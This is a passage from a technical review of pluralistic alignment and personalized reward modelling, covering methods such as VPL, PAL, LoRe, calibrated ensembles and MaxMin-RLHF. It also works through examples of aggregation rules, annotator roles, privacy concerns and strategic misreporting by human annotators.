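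VPL's encoder outputs a range of likely positions for each annotator instead of a single one, and the second part of the training loss keeps that range close to a bell curve shared by everyone. VPL needs labels grouped by annotator, and it places a new user by running the encoder on that person's labels.

The encoder can stop passing on any information about the person, a failure known as posterior collapse. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests for this by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in all of someone's pairs, which creates an imaginary person with the opposite preferences. The average position should move to its mirror image, but if the encoder has collapsed, it hardly changes and the reward model treats the two people alike. The paper bases a new training method on this mirror pattern.

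PAL, by Chen and colleagues, models each annotator as having an ideal point in the space of answers and preferring answers closer to it. Each ideal point is a weighted average of a few shared prototypes. Training again uses pairwise labels with annotator identifiers. The original version stores separate weights for each training annotator, so a new user needs new weights. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) instead trained a network to predict the weights from a user's five most recent posts.

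*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines an encoder with shared basis rewards. The encoder estimates a range of positions for each user, and that range shrinks as the user gives more labels. The user's weights on the basis rewards depend on how closely this range matches the range for each basis. The model can therefore adapt to a new user with one pass through the encoder and no further training.

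Their loss also reduces the predicted preference when the basis rewards disagree. If m is the weighted average of the bases' score gaps and v is their weighted variance, the loss for a label is

−ln σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

where π is the ordinary constant, 3.14. Suppose a user has equal weights on two bases with gaps of +3 and −1. Then m = 1 and v = 4, and the probability falls from 73% to 65%. Lee and colleagues treat v as uncertainty, but it would be just as large for someone who certainly cares about both things equally.

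### Gains on real people and on simulated ones

PRISM and Reddit TL;DR are the most commonly used datasets of feedback from real people. In Reddit TL;DR, workers chose between two summaries of a post. The filtered version has only 40 workers, but each gave nearly 4,000 labels. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on both datasets in 2025, and *One Adapts to Any* (2026) repeated the tests with the same kind of split, in which half the annotators are new to the model.

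The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between each method and a single Bradley–Terry reward model. The Reddit figures come from training on 150 labels per worker.

| Method | PRISM, Bose and colleagues | PRISM, *One Adapts to Any* | Reddit, Bose and colleagues | Reddit, *One Adapts to Any* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model's accuracy | 62.5% | 64.4% | 63.7% | 68.1% |
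| VPL | −1.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| PAL | +2.4 | −2.9 | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| LoRe | +8.5 | −1.4 | +2.8 | +0.5 |
| Meta reward modelling | not tested | +0.5 | not tested | +1.2 |

On PRISM, LoRe was 8.5 points more accurate than a single model in the original test but 1.4 points less accurate in the later one. The later result is more plausible, because LoRe originally did as well for new annotators as for those in the training data (71.0% for both), with fewer than four examples per person. Other analyses of PRISM have found that researchers can learn almost nothing stable about an individual from so few labels. On Reddit, the later single model was 4.4 points more accurate than the original one, so part of LoRe's original advantage there may have come from comparing it with a weak model.

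*One Adapts to Any* proposes the method in the last row. Like LoRe, it gives each person weights on shared rewards, but it starts everyone from the same learned weights and adjusts them for each person in one or a few small steps. Training also puts more emphasis on people whose labels the model predicts badly. The table shows the version that starts from the same pretrained model as the other methods. A version with a newer starting model gained 0.9 and 1.6 points, but that model was already more accurate before personalization.

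Most of the gain came from the shared starting weights. Without them, accuracy on PRISM fell from about 65% to 63%, while removing the extra emphasis on difficult users lowered it by only about 0.3 points. Each adjustment during training on PRISM was a single step with a learning rate of 0.001, so people's final weights may have differed very little. Scoring everyone with the unadjusted starting weights as well would show whether personalization adds anything.

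*One Adapts to Any* also reports that accuracy for the worst-predicted 10% of PRISM users was only 38%, below chance. Choosing the worst users after the test guarantees a low figure, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. If the model were 65% accurate for every user and each had ten test pairs, the worst tenth would average about 37% by luck alone.

Lee and colleagues report that their method beat VPL, PAL, LoRe and a single model on both datasets. But in all three papers, the researchers' own method performed best. An independent test with equal tuning for every method would be more convincing, especially if it used more of the thousands of labels available from each Reddit worker.

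Gains on simulated people are much larger. The PersonalLLM dataset simulates each person with a random set of weights on ten existing reward models. When each simulated person closely followed one of these ten, LoRe reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for a single model, 86.5% for VPL and 85.7% for PAL. These people's preferences are weighted sums of shared rewards, as LoRe assumes. The result shows that LoRe can recover this structure from 45 labels per person in training and 9 per new person, but it doesn't show that real annotators' preferences have it.

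Wu and Bodhwani point out that a system that accurately predicts individual preferences doesn't necessarily cover the range of views in the population.

### Matching disagreement without clusters

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small ensemble of reward models without assigning people to clusters. They argue that preferences are fluid and depend on context, so a person may not have one set of priorities that applies everywhere. They train the ensemble so that its weighted votes split the same way as the annotators' votes. If 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score A higher.

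The loss is the average of (p̂ − p)², where p is the share of annotators who preferred A and p̂ is the weighted share of reward models that do. The researchers build the ensemble one model at a time:

1. Train the first reward model on the vote shares.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's current vote share from the annotators' share.
3. Train another reward model on these differences.
4. Choose new weights for all the models so that their combined votes fit as well as possible, then return to step 2.

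Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A and the first model votes for A. The ensemble's share of votes for A is then 1, so the difference from the annotators' share is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which pushes the second model towards B. If the second model votes for B, weighting the two models 0.6 and 0.4 reproduces the annotators' split.

The method needs votes from several annotators on each pair of answers, but it doesn't need annotator identifiers. On held-out prompts from MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and Reddit TL;DR, two to four reward models together fitted the vote shares better than any single model could if it always picked the same answer for a given pair. The result was similar on PersonalLLM's simulated votes, and improvement slowed after about six models.

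This is a real gain on human data, but the baseline is easy to beat. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a single model that always picks A has a squared error of 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 60% and have no error. The ensemble helps more in the next step, when each reward model trains its own language model and the answers together reflect the split, whereas a single reward would push one language model towards A.

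Halpern and colleagues point out that a calibrated ensemble doesn't reveal viewpoints, because different populations can produce the same vote shares. The ensemble might combine a preference for blunt answers with a preference for long ones, even though the annotators who like bluntness prefer short answers. Small groups also have little effect on the loss. Ignoring a 5% minority who all disagree with everyone else on a pair adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to the squared error.

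With few annotators per pair, the vote shares are noisy. If 60% of the population prefers A and four people vote, the observed share differs from 0.6 by chance. This adds 0.6 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.06 to the expected squared error of any ensemble, even a perfect one. Developers should therefore compare ensembles with each other and not expect an error near zero.

A new user is not yet assigned to any reward model in the ensemble. The developer can pick the model that best fits a preference the user states, or apply the mixture formula to a few of the user's labels. However, the reward models may not correspond to any real group.

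### Predicting a spread of scores

Reward models that give each answer a range of scores, like the one Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, also work without identifiers. In the common Gaussian version, people's scores for an answer follow a bell curve with average r and standard deviation s. The probability that someone prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The loss is −Σ [v ln P + (1 − v) ln(1 − P)], where v is the share of annotators who chose answer 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is itself a special case of a more general model with a distribution of scores.

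Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) proved in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that preference labels can't determine how spread out the rewards are. If two answers' rewards with averages of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 1 fit the data, so do averages of 20 and 10 and standard deviations of 10 and 10, because the probability of preferring the first answer is 76% in both cases. Adding the same number to every average also leaves this probability unchanged. The problem is worse in practice because most datasets have only one pair per prompt. The model then has to estimate two averages and two standard deviations from one vote share and what it knows about similar answers.

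Their solution is to collect two further yes-or-no labels for each answer, called anchors. One records whether the answer is above a low standard, and the other whether it is above a high standard. Let the standards be τ₁ and τ₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the bell-curve values for the shares of people who say yes. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁

Suppose the standards are 0 and 1. If 84% of people put an answer above the low standard and 50% put it above the high one, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so r and s are both 1. If 69% put a second answer above the low standard and 50% put it above the high one, then z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is 0, so r is still 1 but s is 2. The two answers are equally good on average, but people disagree more about the second.

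In their experiments, however, Fang and colleagues took the anchors from an existing reward model or from AI judges. They gave each answer a single score and set the two standards at fixed points in the distribution of scores. These anchors can set the scale, but they can't directly measure how much people disagree, because each answer has only one score.

The results on human data are mixed. Fang and colleagues trained small Llama models on MultiPref. One version of the Gaussian model with anchors scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares. On PPE-P, a test based on human preferences, the same version scored 58.2% and the Bradley–Terry model scored 59.3%. The anchors also add knowledge from another AI model, so the RewardBench gain may not come from modelling disagreement. Without anchors, the Gaussian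 model did about as well as the Bradley–Terry model.

Predicting a spread doesn't place users in groups, so a new user gets the same scores as everyone else.

### Finding directions in anonymized feedback

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, offer a way to personalize for new users even when the training data have no identifiers. They tested it on simulated robots and vehicles, where people compare two recordings of behaviour instead of two answers. The method has four steps:

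1. Train a network to convert each recording into an embedding, without using the preference labels.
2. For every pair, subtract the rejected recording's embedding from the preferred one's.
3. Use principal components analysis to find the main directions in these differences, and keep each direction and its opposite as possible preferences.
4. Ask a new user to compare some pairs, and give more weight to the directions that predict that person's choices.

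The reward is the weighted sum of the directions, applied to a recording's embedding. The weight on a direction is proportional to exp(average of ln σ(d)), where d is how much further the preferred recording lies along that direction than the rejected one. Because the formula uses an average, adding labels makes the weights more stable but doesn't concentrate them on one direction. If one direction gives every label a probability of 0.7 and another gives 0.5, their weights are in the ratio 7 to 5 after five labels or five hundred. In a mixture model, the probability of the first direction would approach 1 as labels accumulated.

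The method was more accurate than a single reward model in all six simulated settings. In a task where different users want a robot arm to reach different goals, accuracy rose from 55% to 94%. In the hardest kitchen task, accuracy rose from 55% to 72%, but the trained robot succeeded only 5% of the time. The success rate was 66% with a version of the method that was given each labeler's identity. There are no results on real people or on language models.

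The method is still limited by anonymous data. Its third step depends on the product of each difference with itself, which stays the same when a label is reversed because only the sign of the difference changes. The labels therefore affect which directions the analysis finds only through the overall average. Those directions describe how recordings vary rather than how people vary. The two roughly coincided in these simulations because each user wanted one of a few distinct goals. In answers from a language model, the largest directions might be length, format and topic.

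### Starting from a Q study

The clusters that a mixture model finds depend on its starting point and have no names. A Q study could help with both weaknesses, but no published work appears to have tested this proposal.

In the earlier illustration, 60 of the 200 annotators completed Q-sorts, and 39 of them defined viewpoints A (19 people), B (15) and C (5). With 300 labels from each person, the developer has 5,700 labels for A, 4,500 for B and 1,500 for C to train the first version of three output heads, one per viewpoint. EM can then use the other 161 annotators' labels to assign them to viewpoints, and retrain the heads. It should also be able to reassign the original 39, because people who sort statements alike may not choose the same answers.

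A Q-sort could also change an annotator's starting probabilities. In the worked example, the five labels raised the probability of the first cluster from 0.6 to 0.89. If the annotator's Q-sort matched the second viewpoint, the developer might start from 0.2 instead, and the same labels would raise the probability to 0.57. The right starting value depends on how often people's Q-sorts match their choices, which the developer can estimate from annotators who have done both tasks. If the match is weak, the Q-sorts should have little influence.

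The statements that distinguish a viewpoint could describe its cluster in readable terms, but only if the cluster still contains most of the people who defined the viewpoint. If 16 of the 19 annotators who defined viewpoint A remain together after training, the description is probably still useful. If only nine do, the cluster represents something else, and the developer should describe it from its members' choices.

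To find out whether the Q study helped, the developer can run EM from the Q-based clusters and from, say, 20 random starting points, then compare how well each result predicts held-out labels. If the random starts do just as well and group the same people together, the Q study has added descriptions but hasn't improved the rewards.

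## Deciding how a model should act on several viewpoints

When clusters prefer different answers, the developer still has to decide which answer the model should give, even with an accurate reward model for each cluster, and the preference labels can't determine that choice.

### One example and three decisions

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The model can give a blunt answer, a balanced one or a gentle one, and two groups of people score each one out of 10.

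| Answer | Majority (65%) | Minority (35%) | Average | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 9 | 1 | 6.2 | 1 |
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Gentle | 2 | 9 | 4.45 | 2 |

A developer who maximises the average gives everyone the blunt answer, while one who protects the worse-off group gives everyone the balanced answer. If the model can identify a user's group, it can give each group its favourite answer, and both get a 9.

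The blunt answer has the highest average only if the majority's weight is above 62.5%. The balanced answer has the highest average between 43% and 62.5%, and the gentle answer does below 43%. Overestimating the majority's share by three percentage points could therefore change which answer everyone receives. A developer who gave each cluster equal weight would choose the balanced answer.

The usual argument for adding up people's utilities is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to RLHF. The theorem shows that if individuals and society both have consistent preferences over gambles, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. Critics object that the sum ignores how utility is distributed, so a 9 for one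 group can make up for a 1 for the other. Halpern and colleagues describe a compromise called Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them. When each group's utility is raised to the power of that group's share, the blunt answer gets 9^0.65 × 1^0.35 = 4.2, the balanced one 6 and the gentle one 3.4.

### Putting the groups on one scale

All these rules assume that a 6 from one group means as much as a 6 from the other. We can't check this from preference labels, because adding a constant to all of one group's scores doesn't change the predicted labels. If we add 10 to the minority's scores, they become 11, 16 and 19. The majority now has the lower score for every answer, so a rule that protects the "worse-off" group selects the blunt answer.

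The average avoids this problem because it rises by the same 3.5 points for every answer. But it does depend on how widely each group's scores are spread. Doubling the minority's scores changes the averages to 6.55, 8.1 and 7.6, and the balanced answer wins. In a reward model, the spread reflects how consistently people choose as well as how much they care. If two people care equally, but one labels while tired and picks the gentler answer 73% of the time instead of 90%, that person's preference counts less than half as much.

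Asking for numerical ratings doesn't solve this. *PEBS* (2026) points out that some annotators keep their ratings within a narrow part of a 0–100 scale, some spread them widely, and some start from a different baseline.

A common remedy is to normalise the scores, so that each group's least favourite answer gets 0 and its favourite gets 1. In the example, the majority's scores become 1, 0.57 and 0 and the minority's become 0, 0.63 and 1, which changes none of the decisions. But normalising treats every group as having the same amount at stake on every prompt. If the minority hardly cared, with true scores of 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, normalising would turn these into 0, 0.5 and 1. A rule that protects the worse-off group would then lower the majority's score by 3 points on the original scale to raise the minority's by 0.1.

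A developer can remove the arbitrary constants by measuring each group's scores from a shared reference, such as the answer the model gave before training. Differences in the spread of scores between groups are harder to correct. Asking people how much an answer matters to them would help, but someone would still have to decide whether the two groups' replies mean the same thing.

### Averages and the worst-off group

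A weighted average is the easiest rule to train on. The developer multiplies each cluster's reward by a chosen weight, adds up the results, and runs the rest of RLHF as usual. This at least makes the weights explicit, whereas with pooled labels they depend on who happened to label which examples.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a language model to protect the worst-off group. It first learns the clusters and their reward models with a version of EM that puts each annotator in exactly one cluster. It then repeats two steps: find the cluster whose reward model gives the current answers the lowest average score, and update the language model to raise that score.

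In a small test, 80% of simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. This case is easier than the business-plan example because a review can satisfy both groups at once.

In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated the annotators. A single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy when the two groups were equal in size, but with only 42% accuracy when the other group was ten times larger. The researchers then compared the trained language models' answers with those of the original model, Tulu 2. On one dataset, the max–min model won 57.5% of comparisons for the first group and 60.0% for the second. A model trained on a single reward learned from the 10:1 data won 55.1% and 45.1%.

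The max–min model apparently learned from equal numbers of annotators in each group, so a single-reward model trained on equal numbers is a fairer comparison. That model had win rates of 56.0% and 52.0%. Across the three datasets, the max–min model's average win rate was 1.4 to 4.8 points higher. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, so these gains could be due to chance. The max–min method also compares raw rewards, so an arbitrary constant can determine which cluster counts as worst off.

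*MPO* (2025) adds that methods of this kind are unstable and take a lot of compute to train, and proposes a less compute-intensive way of combining preferences after training. Other successors replace the strict minimum with weights that adapt during training. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared adaptive weights with the strict minimum. In one setting, the worst-served group scored higher with adaptive weights (about 0.31) than with the strict minimum (0.28), even though the strict minimum aims directly at raising the lowest score, but the strict minimum made the groups' scores slightly more equal.

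*APPA* (2026) also uses adaptive weights. It averages each group's scores over all test questions and uses the lowest average to measure how well the model serves the worst-served group. A group that the model serves well on most subjects but very badly on one could therefore still look well served.

### Giving different users different answers

Routing assigns each user to a cluster and answers with that cluster's model. In the example, a minority user who is assigned correctly with probability p gives an average score of 9p + 1(1 − p), which exceeds the balanced answer's 6 only when p is above 62.5%. For a majority user the threshold is 57%. At 80% accuracy the averages rise to 7.4 for the minority and 7.6 for the majority, but one user in five still gets an answer they would score 1 or 2. It may be better to give the balanced answer when the assignment is uncertain.

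Real users also belong to several groups at once. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for overlapping groups that needs only one comparison per person. For each group, it guarantees that no fixed mix of answers would beat the model's answers by much in comparisons averaged over the group's members. If people's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and their choices are equally noisy, this also guarantees each group a share of the best average utility any fixed mix could give it. With unlimited data, that share is about 40% at the noise level in the earlier distortion example (β = 5).

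The guarantee is weak because it covers the worst case. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, the share approaches 100%, provided the model is free to give that answer. Groups based on a shared viewpoint therefore benefit more than groups whose members only share an age or a country. Small groups need more data; for the same margin of error, a group with 5% of users needs a sample about 20 times as large as the whole population would.

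Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, or about 93% of the best achievable utility. With Nash learning, which searches for a single mix of answers that no other mix beats, the figure was 1.28, or about 78%. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among open-ended answers, and the method requires knowing every user's groups.

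Users can also choose a perspective. Wu and Bodhwani stress that developers should then test whether the answers represent that perspective faithfully, because a model can respond to a label with a stereotype. Users who don't choose would still need a default.

### Several views in one answer

A model can also describe the main positions and leave the choice to the user. This suits disputed public questions better than matters of conduct, since an answer can't both include and omit a warning. The people in the earlier Q illustration who wanted to make up their own minds would like this approach, but someone who wants short answers might not.

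Wu and Bodhwani distinguish covering the range of views from matching how common each view is. Asked whether a city should expand its car-free streets, a model could cover the range by describing every position that people seriously hold, or match the population by giving each position as often as people do, for instance 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Only four of the 29 papers that met their criteria tested coverage, and none of those tested it for particular countries or subgroups.

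Matching the population's proportions can serve individuals badly. If the model gave the blunt answer 65% of the time and the gentle one 35%, regardless of who was asking, the majority would average 6.55 and the minority 3.8. Both groups would do better under routing, and the population average of 5.6 is lower than the balanced answer's 6. The argument for random variation is stronger in creative work, because it stops a model from repeating a few high-scoring answers, as Halpern and colleagues note.

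### Juries of reward models

Freedman's Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, which refits people's weights as values change, combines viewpoints by voting. For each request, a language model writes several candidate answers. Each personalised reward model in a jury ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Because the rule uses only the rankings, the arbitrary constants and scales in the models' reward scores don't affect the result.

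Rankings also discard how strongly people feel. In the business-plan example, 65% of jurors would rank the blunt answer first, the balanced one second and the gentle one last, and the rest would rank them in reverse. Plurality voting, instant-runoff voting, Copeland's method (which counts majority wins) and Borda count all choose the blunt answer. None of them can take into account that everyone finds the balanced answer fairly good, because the rankings don't record it.

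Adding a near-copy of an answer can also change the result. Suppose the language model also writes a slightly worse paraphrase of the balanced answer. The balanced answer now wins 66.7% of its comparisons on average and the blunt one wins 65%, so the Borda winner changes even though nobody has changed their opinion. Freedman mainly used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices, because near-copies don't affect its result.

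In the experiment, Freedman's simulated annotators from three centuries served as jurors on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all 30 jurors came from one century, the four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in 7 of 9 cases. When juries were drawn evenly from the three centuries, the rules agreed on one of the three questions. Under instant-runoff voting, the mixed jury's most frequent winner on marriage won in 41% of 200 random draws of jurors, so the outcome depended heavily on who was picked. Because Freedman wrote each century's values by hand, the experiment illustrates how much the voting rule and the choice of jurors can matter but doesn't measure their effect for real people.

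### How much these choices changed real models

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested several of these choices with human ratings. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The answers came from a model without safety filtering. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

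Some groups judged the answers differently on average. Men rated them 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotypically biased than women did. Ratings of emotional awareness were 27% higher among conservatives than among liberals, and 44% higher among Black participants than among White participants. Participants aged 51 to 60 found the answers 41% less helpful than the youngest participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale.

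The researchers then trained seven language models on different versions of the ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. The table gives the average effects, where negative numbers mean less toxicity. The comparison is with the untrained model in every row except the first three.

| Choice | Version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whose ratings | Liberal instead of conservative | +0.049 emotional awareness |
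| | White instead of Black | +0.046 emotional awareness |
| | Female instead of male | −0.035 toxicity |
| Rating scale | Five points | −0.242 toxicity |
| | Three points | −0.225 toxicity |
| | Two points | −0.198 toxicity |
| Disagreement | Keep every rating | −0.242 toxicity |
| | Average the ratings | −0.229 toxicity |
| | Majority vote | −0.158 toxicity |
| | Use one person's rating | −0.146 toxicity |
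| | Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 toxicity |
| Training method, with both aims | DPO | −0.159 toxicity, +0.084 emotional awareness |
| | GRPO | −0.020 toxicity, +0.029 emotional awareness |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers with each other. Training with DPO on toxicity alone reduced toxicity by 0.243. Adding emotional awareness as a second aim made that reduction about a third smaller and didn't significantly improve emotional awareness.

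Replacing a majority vote with all the ratings changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice as much as replacing men's ratings with women's. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging also reduces each answer's ratings to one number, and it did almost as well as keeping them all, so majority voting may have lost mainly the strength of people's judgements. The version that used only unanimous ratings also had far less data, since people agreed on only about 15% of answers.

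The effects of group membership are hard to interpret as differences in values. Conservative and Black participants judged the original answers more favourably, and the effects may reflect this difference in strictness, which would have left less for training to change. GPT-4o-mini also judged every model by the same standard, so a lower score doesn't show that a model served the people who trained it any worse. Agreement within each group was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect), and five answers per person are too few to show whether the participants held distinct viewpoints.

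### When a cluster's view should count

Whether a cluster deserves any influence depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to make decisions that the developer has agreed to accept.

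The first two columns below give Coyne's recommendations for four questions. The third applies them to a cluster that disagrees with the rest.

| Question | Role | What follows for the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extending the designers' judgement, perhaps with evidence about users | The developer may overrule it, or offer its preferred style as an option |
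| Is it offensive to repeat a word from a song? | Evidence about the community | It counts in proportion to its share of the community |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts | It counts only as far as its members know the subject |
| Should the model take a stance on a political controversy? | Authority | It has a claim to influence, if the annotators are a representative sample |

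The roles also require different ways of choosing annotators. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, on their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This screening makes sense if annotators extend the designers' judgement, but it would defeat a search for viewpoints by removing people with minority views before the search began. After such screening, it would also be misleading to present the result as the public's choice, which Coyne warns could shift responsibility away from the company that kept control.

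If instructions are vague, annotators have to guess their role, so some may judge "harmless" by company policy and others by their personal standard. The developer should decide the annotators' role before labeling begins.

Coyne recommends separate training pipelines for different kinds of question. This fits well with using clusters, since a cluster could influence the model's tone without influencing what it says about medical facts. But someone has to sort the questions, and a developer who wants to keep control can classify a contested question as a matter of style.

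### Clusters that prefer harmful answers

Rules that help a small minority can also help a dangerous one. Suppose 98% of people score a refusal at 8 and instructions for hurting someone at 2, while the other 2% score them at 1 and 9. Averaging favours the refusal, by 7.86 to 2.14. Protecting the worst-off cluster favours the instructions, because their lowest score is 2 and the refusal's is 1. Routing would also give the 2% the instructions.

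A cluster that opposes refusals may also be right. Its members might be nurses who need to know about overdoses, security testers, or adults who are tired of warnings about their hobbies. Dismissing them all as unsafe would repeat the mistake of filtering out annotators for having permissive views. The developer can learn more by checking which of three kinds of request the cluster wants answered: harmless ones, ones that endanger only the person asking, and ones that endanger others. Support for answering harmless requests is good evidence that the model refuses too much. Reasonable people disagree about requests that endanger only the person asking, because that person's freedom conflicts with the developer's concern for their safety. When a request endangers others, no user's preference can override the potential victims' claim to protection, and those victims may not be among the annotators.

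If no cluster may override a limit, the developer should remove answers that violate it before any reward model scores them. The clusters can then influence the choice among the remaining answers. Subtracting a penalty from the scores of prohibited answers is less safe, because a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty and reward scales are partly arbitrary.

Setting the limits raises the same question of whose judgement counts. Coyne argues that even annotators with authority have limited discretion, because their idea of "harmful" must be reasonable. He also warns that leaving decisions to designers risks elitism and paternalism. A short public list of limits that a representative group can review would reduce that risk. But requiring every cluster's approval, as the group-aware consensus in Collective Constitutional AI roughly does, would let any cluster veto the limits meant to restrain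 it.

### Echo chambers and hidden profiles

Halpern and colleagues note that giving people the answers they prefer can narrow the information they receive and reinforce what they already believe, and that some researchers have therefore called for limits on personalisation. The two 9s in the business-plan example measure only how much people like the answers. Members of the minority may lose money if they keep hearing gentle praise for bad plans.

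However, a single model for everyone can also narrow debate by giving millions of people the same framing. Much personalisation is harmless, such as telling two users that their plans have the same flaw and varying only the tone. A reasonable approach is to personalise length, tone and format freely, keep factual claims the same for everyone, and show opposing positions on disputed questions even to users who would rather not see them.

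Routing also requires information about users. Brodkey and colleagues assume that a system can infer group membership from custom instructions, settings and stored memory. This spares people a questionnaire and can make a model more useful from the first conversation, but it can also reveal something sensitive. The two clusters that Sorensen and colleagues found in American survey answers largely separated conservatives from liberals, so a label such as "cluster 2" could effectively record someone's politics. The label may also be wrong, and users can't correct a profile they don't know exists.

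Asking users which viewpoint they want is safer than inferring it. A developer can describe the viewpoints in plain words, let users pick one or none, and store only that choice. If the system does infer a viewpoint, users should be able to see it, change it and switch it off. Annotators need similar protection. Ali and colleagues told their participants that the ratings would help train future models, but agreeing to that does not mean agreeing to a lasting profile of one's values.

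### Annotators who misreport

Once clusters affect what a model does, annotators can gain by exaggerating. In the business-plan example, a rule that protects the worse-off group selects the balanced answer when everyone is honest. If the minority lowers its score for that answer from 6 to 1, the lowest group scores become 1 for blunt, 1 for balanced and 2 for gentle. The rule then selects the gentle answer, which the minority scores 9 and the majority scores 2. With preference labels, the minority could get the same result by choosing at random between the blunt and balanced answers.

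*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that MaxMin-RLHF is open to such manipulation. It also shows that a single dishonest labeller can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad under another method, which adds up people's utilities cautiously. In the proof's example, a labeller who disagrees strongly with everyone else gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

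This is a worst case, and paid annotators rarely have a reason to attempt it. They may not know how the developer will combine their labels, and the model's behaviour may hardly affect them. Users, employees or campaigners who care about the result have a stronger incentive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that ordinary pooled training can also reward misreporting when preferences differ between groups, so avoiding clusters doesn't remove the problem.

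Asking people to label the same items again won't identify someone who exaggerates consistently. Capping each person's influence helps against individuals, but not against a coordinated group. Keeping the rule for combining clusters secret would make it harder to exploit, but people would then have to supply labels without knowing how the developer will use them.
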